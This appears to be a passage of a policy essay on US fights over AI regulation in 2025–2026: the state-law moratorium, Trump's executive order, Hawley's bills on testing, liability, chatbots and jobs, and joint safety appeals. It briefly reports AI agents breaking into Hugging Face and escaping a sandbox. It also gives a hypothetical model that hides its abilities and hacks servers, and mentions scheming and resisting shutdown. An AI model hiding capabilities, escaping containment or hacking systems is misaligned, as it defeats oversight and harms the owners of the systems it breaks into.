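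Conflicting rules would also burden small firms most. The American Innovators Network, which speaks for start-ups, called compliance on "a paper-thin budget" a complete barrier to entry in a collection of endorsements published by Cruz's committee. Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, gave an example of conflicting requirements at a debate described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Some laws require online services to verify users' ages while restricting the collection or storage of the personal information needed to do so. CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Most of this is extra tax revenue expected from faster adoption of AI, so the figure depends on CCIA's assumption that state laws slow adoption a great deal.

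Some supporters of the moratorium also cited competition with China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it would let American companies develop technology for the military and critical industries without interference from "anti-innovation politicians". Ryan Fournier, the chairman of Students for Trump, said it would stop California and New York from "handing our future to Communist China". Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, instead argued that a pause would give Congress time to write consistent rules based on evidence.

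The populists replied to Rinehart that Congress had already had time and done little with it. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) quotes Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, telling colleagues that the states had passed the protections for children and performers that Congress had not. A ten-year moratorium would also have removed much of the pressure on Congress to do better, since companies have a strong reason to accept even a fairly strict federal law when the alternative is fifty sets of state rules.

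Eric Lucero, a Republican state legislator in Minnesota, observed of the patchwork of state AI laws that many other industries already work under different state and local rules. Legislators can also exempt small firms, as a 2026 Utah bill did by covering only developers of very large models. As with Hawley's proposals, the argument about competition with China applies to some laws much more than to others. The moratorium would have blocked even Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice without consent and has little bearing on a race with China. Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that opposed the moratorium, told the Associated Press for *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) that all conservatives wanted to beat China and merely had "different prescriptions".

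The AI industry was also divided. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) reports that the moratorium was the top priority of Microsoft and Meta, and Bellan's *US Senate removes controversial 'AI moratorium' from budget bill* (2025) lists Altman and Andreessen among its supporters. But Amodei, one of Bannon's four horsemen, opposed it, as Bannon did. Anthropic lobbied against the moratorium and Amodei attacked it in The New York Times, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported.

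### The collapse of the compromise

Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican and prominent Trump loyalist, had voted for the bill in the House. On 3 June she announced that she had not known the moratorium was in it. She called the moratorium a violation of states' rights and promised to vote against the bill if the Senate kept the clause. At a hearing two days later, according to MeriTalk, she described the clause as "a pause for 10 years in federalism". Democrats mocked her for not reading the bill, but she had leverage because the House had passed it by a single vote. Caldwell (2025), in *Speaker Johnson, Marjorie Taylor Greene at Loggerheads on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, reported that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, considered the moratorium vital to national security and suggested that it would stay.

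In late June, 17 Republican governors, most of the party's governors, asked the Senate to remove the provision barring states from regulating AI. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary, led them, and Deseret News (2025) names Spencer Cox of Utah among the signatories. Dozens of state attorneys general also objected. In the Senate, Hawley and Rand Paul of Kentucky already opposed it.

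Blackburn had been the most outspoken Republican critic, but over the last weekend of June she made a deal with Cruz. The deal shortened the moratorium to five years and let states keep enforcing general laws, such as those on child safety online and the use of a person's voice or likeness, but those laws could address AI only "without undue or disproportionate burden". The Institute for Law and AI warned that this phrase would cause lawsuits and might not protect the laws Blackburn cared about. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who supported the moratorium, thought the new wording made those laws safer. The warning was reasonable, since a law against copying voices with AI is meant to burden AI, and courts would have had to decide how much burden was too much.

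On the morning of 30 June, the moratorium seemed to have enough votes. Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer who heads the Article III Project, called Bannon and asked to take over the first hour of *War Room*. Davis considered the compromise "actually worse than the original". On air he denounced it as an "AI amnesty" and urged listeners to call their senators. Bannon then told Blackburn by phone that his audience would support her if she withdrew. At about six that evening he announced that she had withdrawn, and she confirmed it two hours later. She and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, then proposed an amendment to strike the whole provision.

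Davis was also lobbying the White House. He said he had texted Trump, advising him to stay neutral despite heavy pressure from Cruz, Lutnick and David Sacks. Sacks, a venture capitalist, was Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency and the tech right's main advocate inside the administration. According to Cruz, Trump had privately called the compromise "a terrific agreement", but Trump made no public statement during the night. Shortly after four in the morning on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Cruz himself voted to remove it. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who opposed Trump's wider bill, voted to keep it.

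The contest was closer than the margin suggests. With Blackburn, Hawley and Paul joining the Democrats, Nguyen counted the Senate as tied at 50 to 50, and an amendment fails on a tie. Susan Collins of Maine, a moderate Republican, then gave the amendment a majority. The remaining Republicans could no longer save the provision, and Trump had not asked them to try. Although the 99 votes are poor evidence that all those senators agreed with Bannon, they are good evidence that few Republican senators would take a political risk for the industry when Trump stayed silent.

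### Which arguments counted

Blackburn's vote mattered most. In a statement carried by MeriTalk, she said the compromise could let Big Tech continue to "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", and that Congress should not block state protections until it had passed its own laws on children's safety and privacy. By "creators" she meant mainly Nashville's musicians, who had championed the ELVIS Act.

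Opponents also objected to the moratorium on child-safety grounds. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who had sued the maker of a chatbot that she said drove her 14-year-old son to suicide, wrote that the moratorium would let companies release dangerous products "with impunity". Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Transformer for *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that her legislature had just passed an AI-related law to protect children, and that if the state lost it, legislators would have to wait two years to do anything about it.

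Federalism mattered most to the governors and to Paul, who wanted states to be free to experiment. Some Republican senators also worried about their states' broadband grants, according to Axios (2025). But Thierer, whose own proposal had failed, called animosity towards Big Tech "the differentiating factor". Many conservatives believed that social media companies had suppressed their speech during the pandemic and around elections, and did not want to do the same industry a favour. Cruz blamed China, California's Democratic governor, a teachers' union leader and left-wing groups, but did not mention the Republican governors.

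There is no sign that transhumanism changed any vote. Blackburn, Greene, Paul and the governors did not cite it among their reasons. Davis complained of stolen copyrights, harm to children and censorship of conservatives. Even Bannon, whose programme had a transhumanism editor, told Nguyen that he was against "completely unregulated AI" in the hands of a few men, including Sacks. Greene came closest to a larger fear when she said that even experts did not know what AI might become capable of, but that is an argument about safety, and she used it to defend the states' power to regulate AI.

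The critique of transhumanism may still have had an indirect influence. *War Room* had spent years warning its audience about the industry, and some of those who rang the Senate may have called because of Allen's broadcasts. Davis claimed that 3,000 people made 9,000 contacts with senators' offices in one day, an average of 90 per senator, but nobody has established why they called. The arguments that senators used had the practical advantage that Democrats, Bernie Sanders and the trade unions could share them, whereas Sanders and the unions would not have joined a campaign against blasphemy.

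Bannon's share of the credit is also uncertain. A lobbyist for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of AI, endorsed his and Davis's account of the night. Blackburn's spokeswoman disputed that Bannon had persuaded the senator. Blackburn had opposed the moratorium before he called, so he probably did not change her mind about it, but he may have made it easier for her to abandon a deal that Trump had approved.

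### Trump's executive order

The moratorium's supporters tried again in November 2025 by adding it to the annual defence bill. UnHerd (2025) listed Bannon, Hawley and Paul among the opponents, along with Governors Sarah Huckabee Sanders, Ron DeSantis of Florida and Gavin Newsom of California, a Democrat. Michael Toscano blamed Sacks, telling Weigel (2025) in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that Trump's AI policy was unpopular because his main adviser represented Big Tech, whose interests were "fundamentally misaligned with the base". Sacks warned that week that a reversal of investment in AI could cause a recession.

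This attempt also failed to produce a law, and Trump acted alone, by executive order. A draft of the order leaked in November. AlterNet's *'MAGA hates' key Trump alliance* quotes reporting by Nguyen that the draft would have given Sacks immense influence over AI policy. *War Room* devoted a long segment to the order on 3 December, hoping to repeat its summer success. But an executive order needs no Senate vote, so the audience had no senators to persuade. Trump signed it on 11 December.

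A president cannot cancel a state law by signing an order, so Trump's order relied on lawsuits and money, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains. It told the attorney general to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws in court. To win, the task force must persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law, which is difficult because Congress has passed few AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for BEAD money not needed for building networks. The Senate had struck out a similar condition five months earlier, so a state that loses money can argue that Trump is imposing terms Congress rejected.

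In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sought comment on another proposal, to declare that a state law such as Colorado's AI Act is preempted wherever it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group that has opposed each of these moves, replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

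Legal threats may work without a court victory, however. The Justice Department and Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's act, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker law based mainly on notices to consumers. It is unclear how far the lawsuits caused the change, but a state that doubts it can afford a long case against the federal government has a reason to accept a weaker law.

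In January 2026, Bannon told Mitchell that AI policy was the hardest fight then under way behind the scenes (Mitchell, 2026, *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'*). Mitchell counted four coalitions competing for Trump's attention, three of them united against the tech accelerationists (Perrotta, 2026, *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House's AI Divide With Steve Bannon*). Outnumbering the accelerationists had not helped the three much by May, when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) still described the prevailing view in the White House as light regulation and the removal of most state AI laws.

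### Pressure on Republican states

In Utah, the White House used its influence against a Republican state representative, Doug Fiefia, although the administration's supporters had presented preemption as a defence against California and New York. Fiefia, who once worked in sales at Google, had proposed HB 286, which covered developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold only very large models reach. Its heaviest duties applied to developers with at least $500 million in yearly revenue, which would have had to publish a safety plan, add a child protection plan if minors were likely to use their popular chatbots, and report safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The bill would also have given employees who exposed wrongdoing a right to sue.

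The bill passed a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill then died in the state Senate. The cost to small firms can hardly explain the letter, because the bill did not apply to them. Cato makes a better objection, that a rule about how companies develop their largest models would affect people far outside Utah.

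Utah was part of a wider pattern. Financial Times journalists Miller and Morris wrote that White House allies had spent a year obstructing AI safety legislation in Republican-led states. This put governors such as DeSantis, who had his own AI proposals for Florida, in the awkward position of defending states' rights against a president from their own party.

Fiefia's quarrel with the White House over AI did not ruin him politically. In June he beat a sitting Republican state senator in a primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote. Many things affect a primary in one Utah district, so the result does not prove that voters wanted HB 286. He plans to bring the bill back in 2027.

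### Preemption after the November 2026 elections

Congress had meanwhile begun to discuss a trade in which states would give up some powers and companies would accept federal rules. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of the leading developers twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Fiefia was among 203 state legislators who signed a letter against the freeze, and he later called three years "a lifetime in AI".

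In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from adding new duties for developers in only three areas: transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their rules on children and on those who deploy or use AI. But the three areas cover the core of Fiefia's HB 286. He says Congress should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states, which implies that Congress should handle much of what his own bill covers. He can defend the bill as a stopgap until Congress acts, but he would then have to give up part of it if Congress passed a good law.

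In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, and Trahan proposed to change the bill to "floor preemption". Under a floor, federal law sets a minimum and states may go further, as they do with the minimum wage. The industry wants a ceiling, which states may not exceed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not accepted the change and that Trahan may go ahead without him. A floor would leave much of the patchwork of state laws in place, and somebody would have to decide which state laws count as stricter. For example, a state might require faster incident reports than the federal law, but for fewer kinds of incident.

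PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reported that on 22 November the National Governors Association asked for a national framework in which Washington oversees national and international risks and states keep their authority to protect consumers, workers and children. This division of authority is close to Fiefia's, and Republican and Democratic governors both support it. Sacks, who fought hardest for the opposite policy, no longer advises Trump on AI. The Republican strategist Brendan Steinhauser told Miller and Morris that the party should keep its distance from Sacks.

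The Democrats still cannot pass a floor alone. With 56 seats in the Senate, they need four Republicans to end a filibuster. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives to override him. In 2025 a handful of Republicans were enough to defeat a moratorium because Trump stayed silent, but overriding a veto would require many more to vote against him openly.

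## Hawley's bills on frontier AI, liability and jobs

While Republicans fought over how far states could regulate AI, Hawley worked on federal rules. Between late September and early November 2025, he sponsored or cosponsored four AI bills, each with a Democrat as his main partner, and he added a fifth a year later.

### Testing frontier models

Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* 25 days after the NatCon speech. It covers AI systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as Fiefia's Utah bill. Anyone who designs, owns or substantially modifies such a system counts as a developer, and so does anyone who takes steps to start a training run of that size.

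The Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, would have 90 days to set up a testing programme. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over their code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which determine its behaviour). They could not release the model, even as open source, until they complied. Anyone who refused to take part or released a model anyway would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

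The testers would estimate how likely each model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term covers loss of control, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming behavior", in which a system deceives its designers or operators. It also covers significant damage to civil liberties, competition and "healthy labor markets". Labour markets are an odd thing to test for, because a laboratory that finds a model can do a bookkeeper's work still can't tell whether employers will dismiss their bookkeepers.

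The developer would then receive a report on the risks. The bill sets no pass mark and gives the department no power to block a model because of what the tests find. Anthropic, a company Hawley wants to restrain, went further in a draft bill it circulated in October 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, the draft would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, if a judge agreed. But Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws, which Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would not do.

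Within 360 days the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, and update it every year. The programme would also have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". The bill defines superintelligence unusually, as a system that need only match people at most tasks, rather than far exceed them, but that also might change itself in ways that escape human control. A machine much cleverer than any human would therefore fall outside the definition if its makers could reliably control it. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

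### Making developers pay for harm

On the same day, Hawley joined Dick Durbin of Illinois, the senior Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, in introducing the *AI LEAD Act*, which treats AI systems as products. People who suffer harm could sue a developer for designing a system carelessly, failing to give adequate warnings or breaking an express promise about what the product does. Developers would also be strictly liable for harm from a system that was defective and unreasonably dangerous when they sold or distributed it, meaning they would have to pay even if they had taken "all possible care".

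To win on careless design, a claimant would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. This is difficult with a language model, because even its makers often can't explain why it gave a particular answer. But the bill lets a court infer a defect from the kind of accident that happened. It also counts "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of the design, so a company could not avoid liability simply by saying it never meant the model to act that way.

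Companies could not use their terms of service to take away the right to sue. Individuals could sue, alone or as a group, and so could the federal and state attorneys general. The bill's headings refer to harm "to business or consumer", but the bill doesn't list businesses among those who may sue, so a company that lost money would probably have to rely on an attorney general or on state law.

The fifth bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, followed the July 2026 breach in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share code. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would apply the main federal anti-hacking law to anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes damage. Developers would face civil and criminal liability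 if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place for an agent they knew, or had reason to know, could hack.

Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut and Hawley's partner on the bill, said that it would make the heads of AI companies develop responsibly "or face prison time". Convictions may be hard to win. At a hearing Hawley chaired on 30 September, the law professor Paul Ohm warned that hacking laws can require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders, and recommended strict liability, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The "reason to know" test avoids part of the problem, but prosecutors would still have to connect a particular executive to a missing safeguard.

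### Chatbots and minors

The Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act, or GUARD Act, originally required age checks for the users of almost every chatbot. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called that version a "surveillance and censorship regime". In spring 2026 the Judiciary Committee limited the age checks to "AI companions", meaning chatbots that simulate a lasting relationship or an emotional interaction with the user.

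Under the revised text, companies would have to freeze existing companion accounts until the users proved they were adults, and typing in a date of birth would not be enough. Minors could not use companions. Every public chatbot, companion or not, would have to tell people at the start of each conversation that it is not human. Offering a chatbot would be a crime if the company knew, or recklessly ignored, that the chatbot was engaging minors in sexual conduct or inducing them to commit suicide or violence, with a fine of up to $250,000 per offence.

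*The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, argues that companions can help minors as tutors, coaches or therapists and that the bill cuts parents out of the decision. The bill does lack an exception for parental consent. But ITIF overstates the revised text when it describes the bill as a ban that would keep children off chatbots "entirely", since they could still use a plain homework assistant. The boundary is unclear because "emotional disclosures from the user" can count toward classifying a chatbot as a companion, and teenagers confide in homework assistants too, so a cautious company might check everyone's age.

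### Counting lost jobs

In November 2025, Hawley and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act*, which would only require reporting on how AI affects jobs. Publicly traded companies and federal agencies would have to tell the Labor Department, within 30 days of the end of each quarter, how many people they had laid off, hired or begun to retrain substantially because of AI, and how many vacated positions they had left unfilled because of it. The department would decide which privately held companies also had to report, and would publish the results within 60 days of the quarter's end.

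In the announcement from Senator Warner's office (2025), Hawley justified the bill by citing Amodei's forecast of high unemployment. If the forecast is wrong, the reports should help to show it, so a sceptic of Hawley's theory has more reason to support this bill than any of the other four.

### One model and one employer

Suppose a company called Northgate trains a model called Heron with 3 × 10^26 operations. Northgate has to join the testing programme, and the Department of Energy asks for Heron's weights. The department's testers find that Heron sometimes hides its abilities and can break into poorly protected servers. Northgate receives a report describing both risks and is allowed to release Heron the next day, because it has taken part in the programme as the law requires.

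If Northgate refuses to hand over the weights, it is not allowed to release Heron, and the minimum fine is $365 million a year. That is less than 2 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year. A court could impose more, since the bill sets no maximum, but the minimum alone might not deter a company that expected to earn billions from an early release.

Northgate offers Heron to the public as a plain assistant and as "Ruth", a companion that remembers earlier conversations and tells users it has missed them. Under the GUARD Act, Northgate only has to provide the notices for the assistant, but for Ruth it must also make users prove their age, and a 15-year-old who already has an account loses it.

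Lakeside, a listed insurer, uses Heron to decide claims. Heron wrongly denies a policyholder's claim for an urgent operation, and her health suffers. She can sue Northgate under the AI LEAD Act. Lakeside can have itself dismissed from the case if it neither altered nor misused Heron and Northgate is able to pay. Later, a Heron agent collecting documents for Lakeside breaks into a hospital's server. Under the agent bill, prosecutors would have to show that Northgate knew or should have known that Heron could hack. The government's test report would be strong evidence, but the tests are classified, so the report might be hard to use in court.

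Heron also leads Lakeside to lay off 120 claims clerks in one quarter, leave 40 vacated posts empty, hire ten people to run the system and retrain 30. The bill requires the insurer only to report these figures to the Labor Department. Lakeside doesn't have to pay a tax, give notice or keep anyone on, and the bill sets no penalty for failing to report. Lakeside also decides not to create the 50 graduate posts it would have opened in an ordinary year. The report omits these because the bill counts only posts that somebody recently held, even though slower hiring of young workers is the one effect on employment for which there is already fairly good evidence.

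A clerk who lost her job to Heron could not recover anything under the AI LEAD Act either. The act counts financial injury as harm, but she would have to prove that Heron was defective, and she lost her job because it works. Product liability therefore does not address the populist complaint about jobs, which is about AI that works as intended.

### From the speech to the bills

Hawley carried over several proposals from the speech in reduced form. The evaluation bill includes the inspections of frontier systems he proposed, and the GUARD Act includes the age checks for chatbots. The jobs bill requires quarterly totals instead of a report on each replaced worker. Both the AI LEAD Act and the GUARD Act let states set stronger protections than the federal law, in keeping with his defence of state AI laws.

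None of the five bills would reserve jobs for humans or repeal Section 230. Hawley had already addressed training data in July 2025, in a bill with Blumenthal that would let people sue companies for using their personal data or copyrighted work without consent. The four 2025 bills do not mention transhumanism, and neither they nor the speech's proposals would regulate human enhancement.

Much of the evaluation bill comes from earlier AI policy proposals and safety research, not from the critique of transhumanism. In April 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked for mandatory outside audits, national AI agencies and liability for harm. That September, two years before the speech, Hawley and Blumenthal published a framework for licensing advanced AI. A California bill that the Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored in 2024 used the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the evaluation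 bill. The evaluation bill also takes terms such as scheming, self-replication and automated AI development from safety research.

Safety researchers still want things the bill doesn't provide. Three of the five witnesses at Hawley's hearing came from their field. According to Roll Call, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, asked for evaluators inside the companies while models are in development and internal use. The bill's ban applies only when a model leaves the developer's custody, so it does little to prevent accidents like the escape of OpenAI's agents from a sandbox, a supposedly closed test environment. Krishnan (2026) reported in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that Chris Painter, the president of METR, a non-profit that measures what models can do, asked for more public information about capabilities and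 incidents. Classified tests, however, would mostly inform officials.

Hawley and the researchers also differ over the danger itself. In MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he said he did not know whether AI threatened human existence. He objected that executives talked about the end of the world while asking for an antitrust exemption and a part in writing the rules, and he answered all such proposals with "no, no, no". His opposition to an exemption could put him at odds with safety advocates who want companies to slow down together, because a joint slowdown may require one.

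### Objections and replies

Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) calls the evaluation bill "a de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into active regulation. The blog concedes that the Department of Energy would have no formal power to regulate developers, but it argues that requiring them to hand over information or face a penalty has much the same effect. This is partly right. Unlike a licensing agency, the department could not reject a developer that complied. But the bill does not define participation or set a deadline for the tests. If the department decided that participation required completing the tests, it could delay a release by working slowly, and the bill provides no new money to speed up the work. Setting a deadline would largely answer the objection.

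The sponsors reply that voluntary testing has failed. In a September 2026 letter, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (quoted in Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). At the hearing, Blumenthal dismissed the safety pledge that AI executives had just signed at the White House. Trump called the pledge "morally binding", but Blumenthal objected that companies could choose to stop being morally bound.

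Opponents also fear that the bills would help China. RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) argues that heavy liability would have "a chilling effect" on American development, and compares the agent bill to making carmakers pay when robbers use their cars to get away. The comparison fits a criminal who orders an agent to steal, but it fits poorly with the Hugging Face breach, which was more like a self-driving car crashing into a shop. Hawley replies that every other manufacturer already pays for harm from faulty products, and that AI companies would train their agents more carefully if they had to do the same.

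He is probably right about the incentive, but that leaves open how much time the extra care would take. The GUARD Act and the jobs bill would hardly slow a laboratory. The AI LEAD Act might even favour American developers in their home market. If a foreign developer is beyond the reach of American courts, the business using its model can become liable in its place, which gives companies like Lakeside a reason to avoid Chinese models.

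The bills' wording is also vague. The evaluation bill's definition of losing control includes a system that "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers, which describes many ordinary software faults. This matters little for now because the bill fines developers only for refusing to take part or releasing a model without complying, not for incidents. It would matter much more if Congress copied the definition into a permanent law. The AI LEAD Act's vague wording would have an immediate effect. The act defines an AI system so broadly that a spam filter might qualify, and it lets people sue over a "distortion of a person's behavior" that a reasonable person would find highly offensive, a standard judges would spend years interpreting.

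The act would also apply to harm that occurred before it became law. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* warns that this may be unfair to developers, who could not have known the standard in advance. Without this provision, however, the act would not help parents whose children have already died.

### Republican support

Hawley's main partner on every bill is a Democrat. Any Republican who wants to get a bill past a filibuster has good reason to recruit one, so these partnerships alone do not show that Republicans rejected him. The GUARD Act has 19 cosponsors, six of them Republicans, including Blackburn and Tom Cotton of Arkansas. The Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill*.

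Republicans have been much less supportive of rules for developers. At the September hearing, Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa stressed competition with China. Ashley Moody, also of Florida, showed more interest and asked witnesses about transparency and incident reports. The evaluation bill went to the Commerce Committee under Cruz, who championed the moratorium. Speaker Johnson signalled in September that the House would not act before the elections, and Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX".

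By the latest reports, none of the bills had passed either chamber:

- **Evaluation bill:** Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing Senate leaders for a vote in mid-September 2026.
- **AI LEAD Act:** PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* page still listed it as introduced in August.
- **GUARD Act:** It was waiting for a vote of the full Senate in late June.
- **Jobs bill:** It was still in committee in September, according to PolicySoup's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* page.
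- **Agent bill:** Hawley and Murphy had introduced it by 1 October, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*.

Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Durbin is retiring, so the AI LEAD Act will need a new Democratic sponsor. In the new Senate, Hawley and the Democrats would need three more Republicans to end a filibuster. The GUARD Act's cosponsors could provide those votes, but Hawley was the only Republican sponsor of the bills on testing, liability and jobs when he introduced them.

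## Joint appeals with AI safety groups, 2025 to 2026

Hawley found few Republican partners in the Senate for his rules on AI developers, but outside Congress, right-wing populists joined AI safety advocates in three public appeals between October 2025 and September 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014 to reduce extreme risks from technology, organised all three. The partners agreed easily on a one-sentence statement and, with some reservations, on 33 principles. Bannon and Bernie Sanders agreed on much less when they appeared on stage together and described policies.

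### One sentence on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the project has "strong public buy-in". It does not specify who should impose the prohibition. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) reported the launch on 22 October 2025. The institute has since counted more than 71,000 signatures, including 5,000 that the campaign group Ekō collected.

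Bannon and Glenn Beck, the radio host who founded Blaze Media, were the best-known signatories from the right. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), also lists the evangelical leaders Walter Kim and Johnnie Moore. Moore was one of the pastors who had written to Trump that May. Other signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry.

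The announcement names no Republican then in office and no head of a frontier developer. In *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz recalls that Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did endorse a one-sentence statement in 2023, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The 2023 statement did not include a call to halt AI development.

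Supporters of the 2025 statement disagreed about what it asked for. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Mowshowitz read it as a real but narrow prohibition that would not affect ordinary AI. He pointed out that anyone who thinks superintelligence is many years away should expect the prohibition to change almost nothing until then. This may be why Daron Acemoglu could sign, although he considers much of the industry's talk of superintelligence marketing. It also makes Bannon's signature compatible with his opposition to halting American AI development.

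Alongside the statement, the institute released a poll, which it describes in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). According to the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Some 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 per cent wanted development as quickly as possible. Respondents had just read a short description of the technology, so the poll is better evidence of how people react to the idea than of what they already believed.

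Max Tegmark, the institute's president, announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", counting everyone who did not choose the fastest option as an opponent of the race. The 64 per cent figure is more defensible, but it combines people who want to wait with people who never want superintelligence built. These two groups would disagree about building it if scientists declared it safe. The signatories might also disagree, because a finding that superintelligence is controllable would not resolve Bannon's objection that transhumanism mocks God.

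### Thirty-three principles

In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute gathered its partners in New Orleans to agree on a longer text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which it published on 4 March. According to Ground News' *Future of Life Institute Releases Pro-Human AI Declaration*, more than 40 groups backed it at first, and the organisers deliberately left out Altman and Musk. Its signatories later numbered over 900 individuals and 313 organisations.

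The right was better represented than in October. Bannon and Beck signed again, joined by Joe Allen, Michael Toscano and Ryan Anderson, president of the conservative Ethics and Public Policy Center. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the American Federation of Teachers and Progressive Democrats of America also signed. The safety movement's signatories included ControlAI, PauseAI and the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The list in the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) includes both Allen, who made his name attacking transhumanists, and Effective Altruism Estonia.

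The principles address a concern of each of these groups. For safety researchers, they repeat the October sentence and call for a ban on systems that copy themselves or resist shutdown. Religious conservatives get protection for family, friendship and "faith communities", and a rule that AI must never become a legal person. Parents get tests of chatbots for suicide risk before release, and critics of corporate power get opposition to monopolies and criminal penalties for some executives. The signatories go further than Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill by calling for independent overseers who can prohibit a system before anyone develops it.

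The critique of transhumanism appears in the preamble, which warns that "an influential fringe even advocates altering or replacing humanity itself". That phrase combines enhancement with succession. The word "fringe" is much more careful than Toscano's statement in the institute's press release, where he accused both Silicon Valley and the federal government of "a transhumanist project to supplant the human person" (quoted in Hardin, 2026, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*). The critique provides a reason for concern about AI, but, as in Hawley's proposals, it leads to no rule about embryos or implants, and none of the 33 principles would restrict human enhancement.

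The principles contain surprisingly little about employment for a text that begins with a "race to replace" human workers. They state that prosperity should "be shared broadly" and that changes to work should have democratic support, but they do not protect any job. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the main American trade union federation, therefore added its own statement. It supported "the spirit" of the principles but asked for stronger bargaining rights and a say for workers in how companies develop AI. It also refused to concede that AI adoption is inevitable. The Project Liberty Institute signed with a different reservation, that the provisions on liability and competition needed more work before they could become policy.

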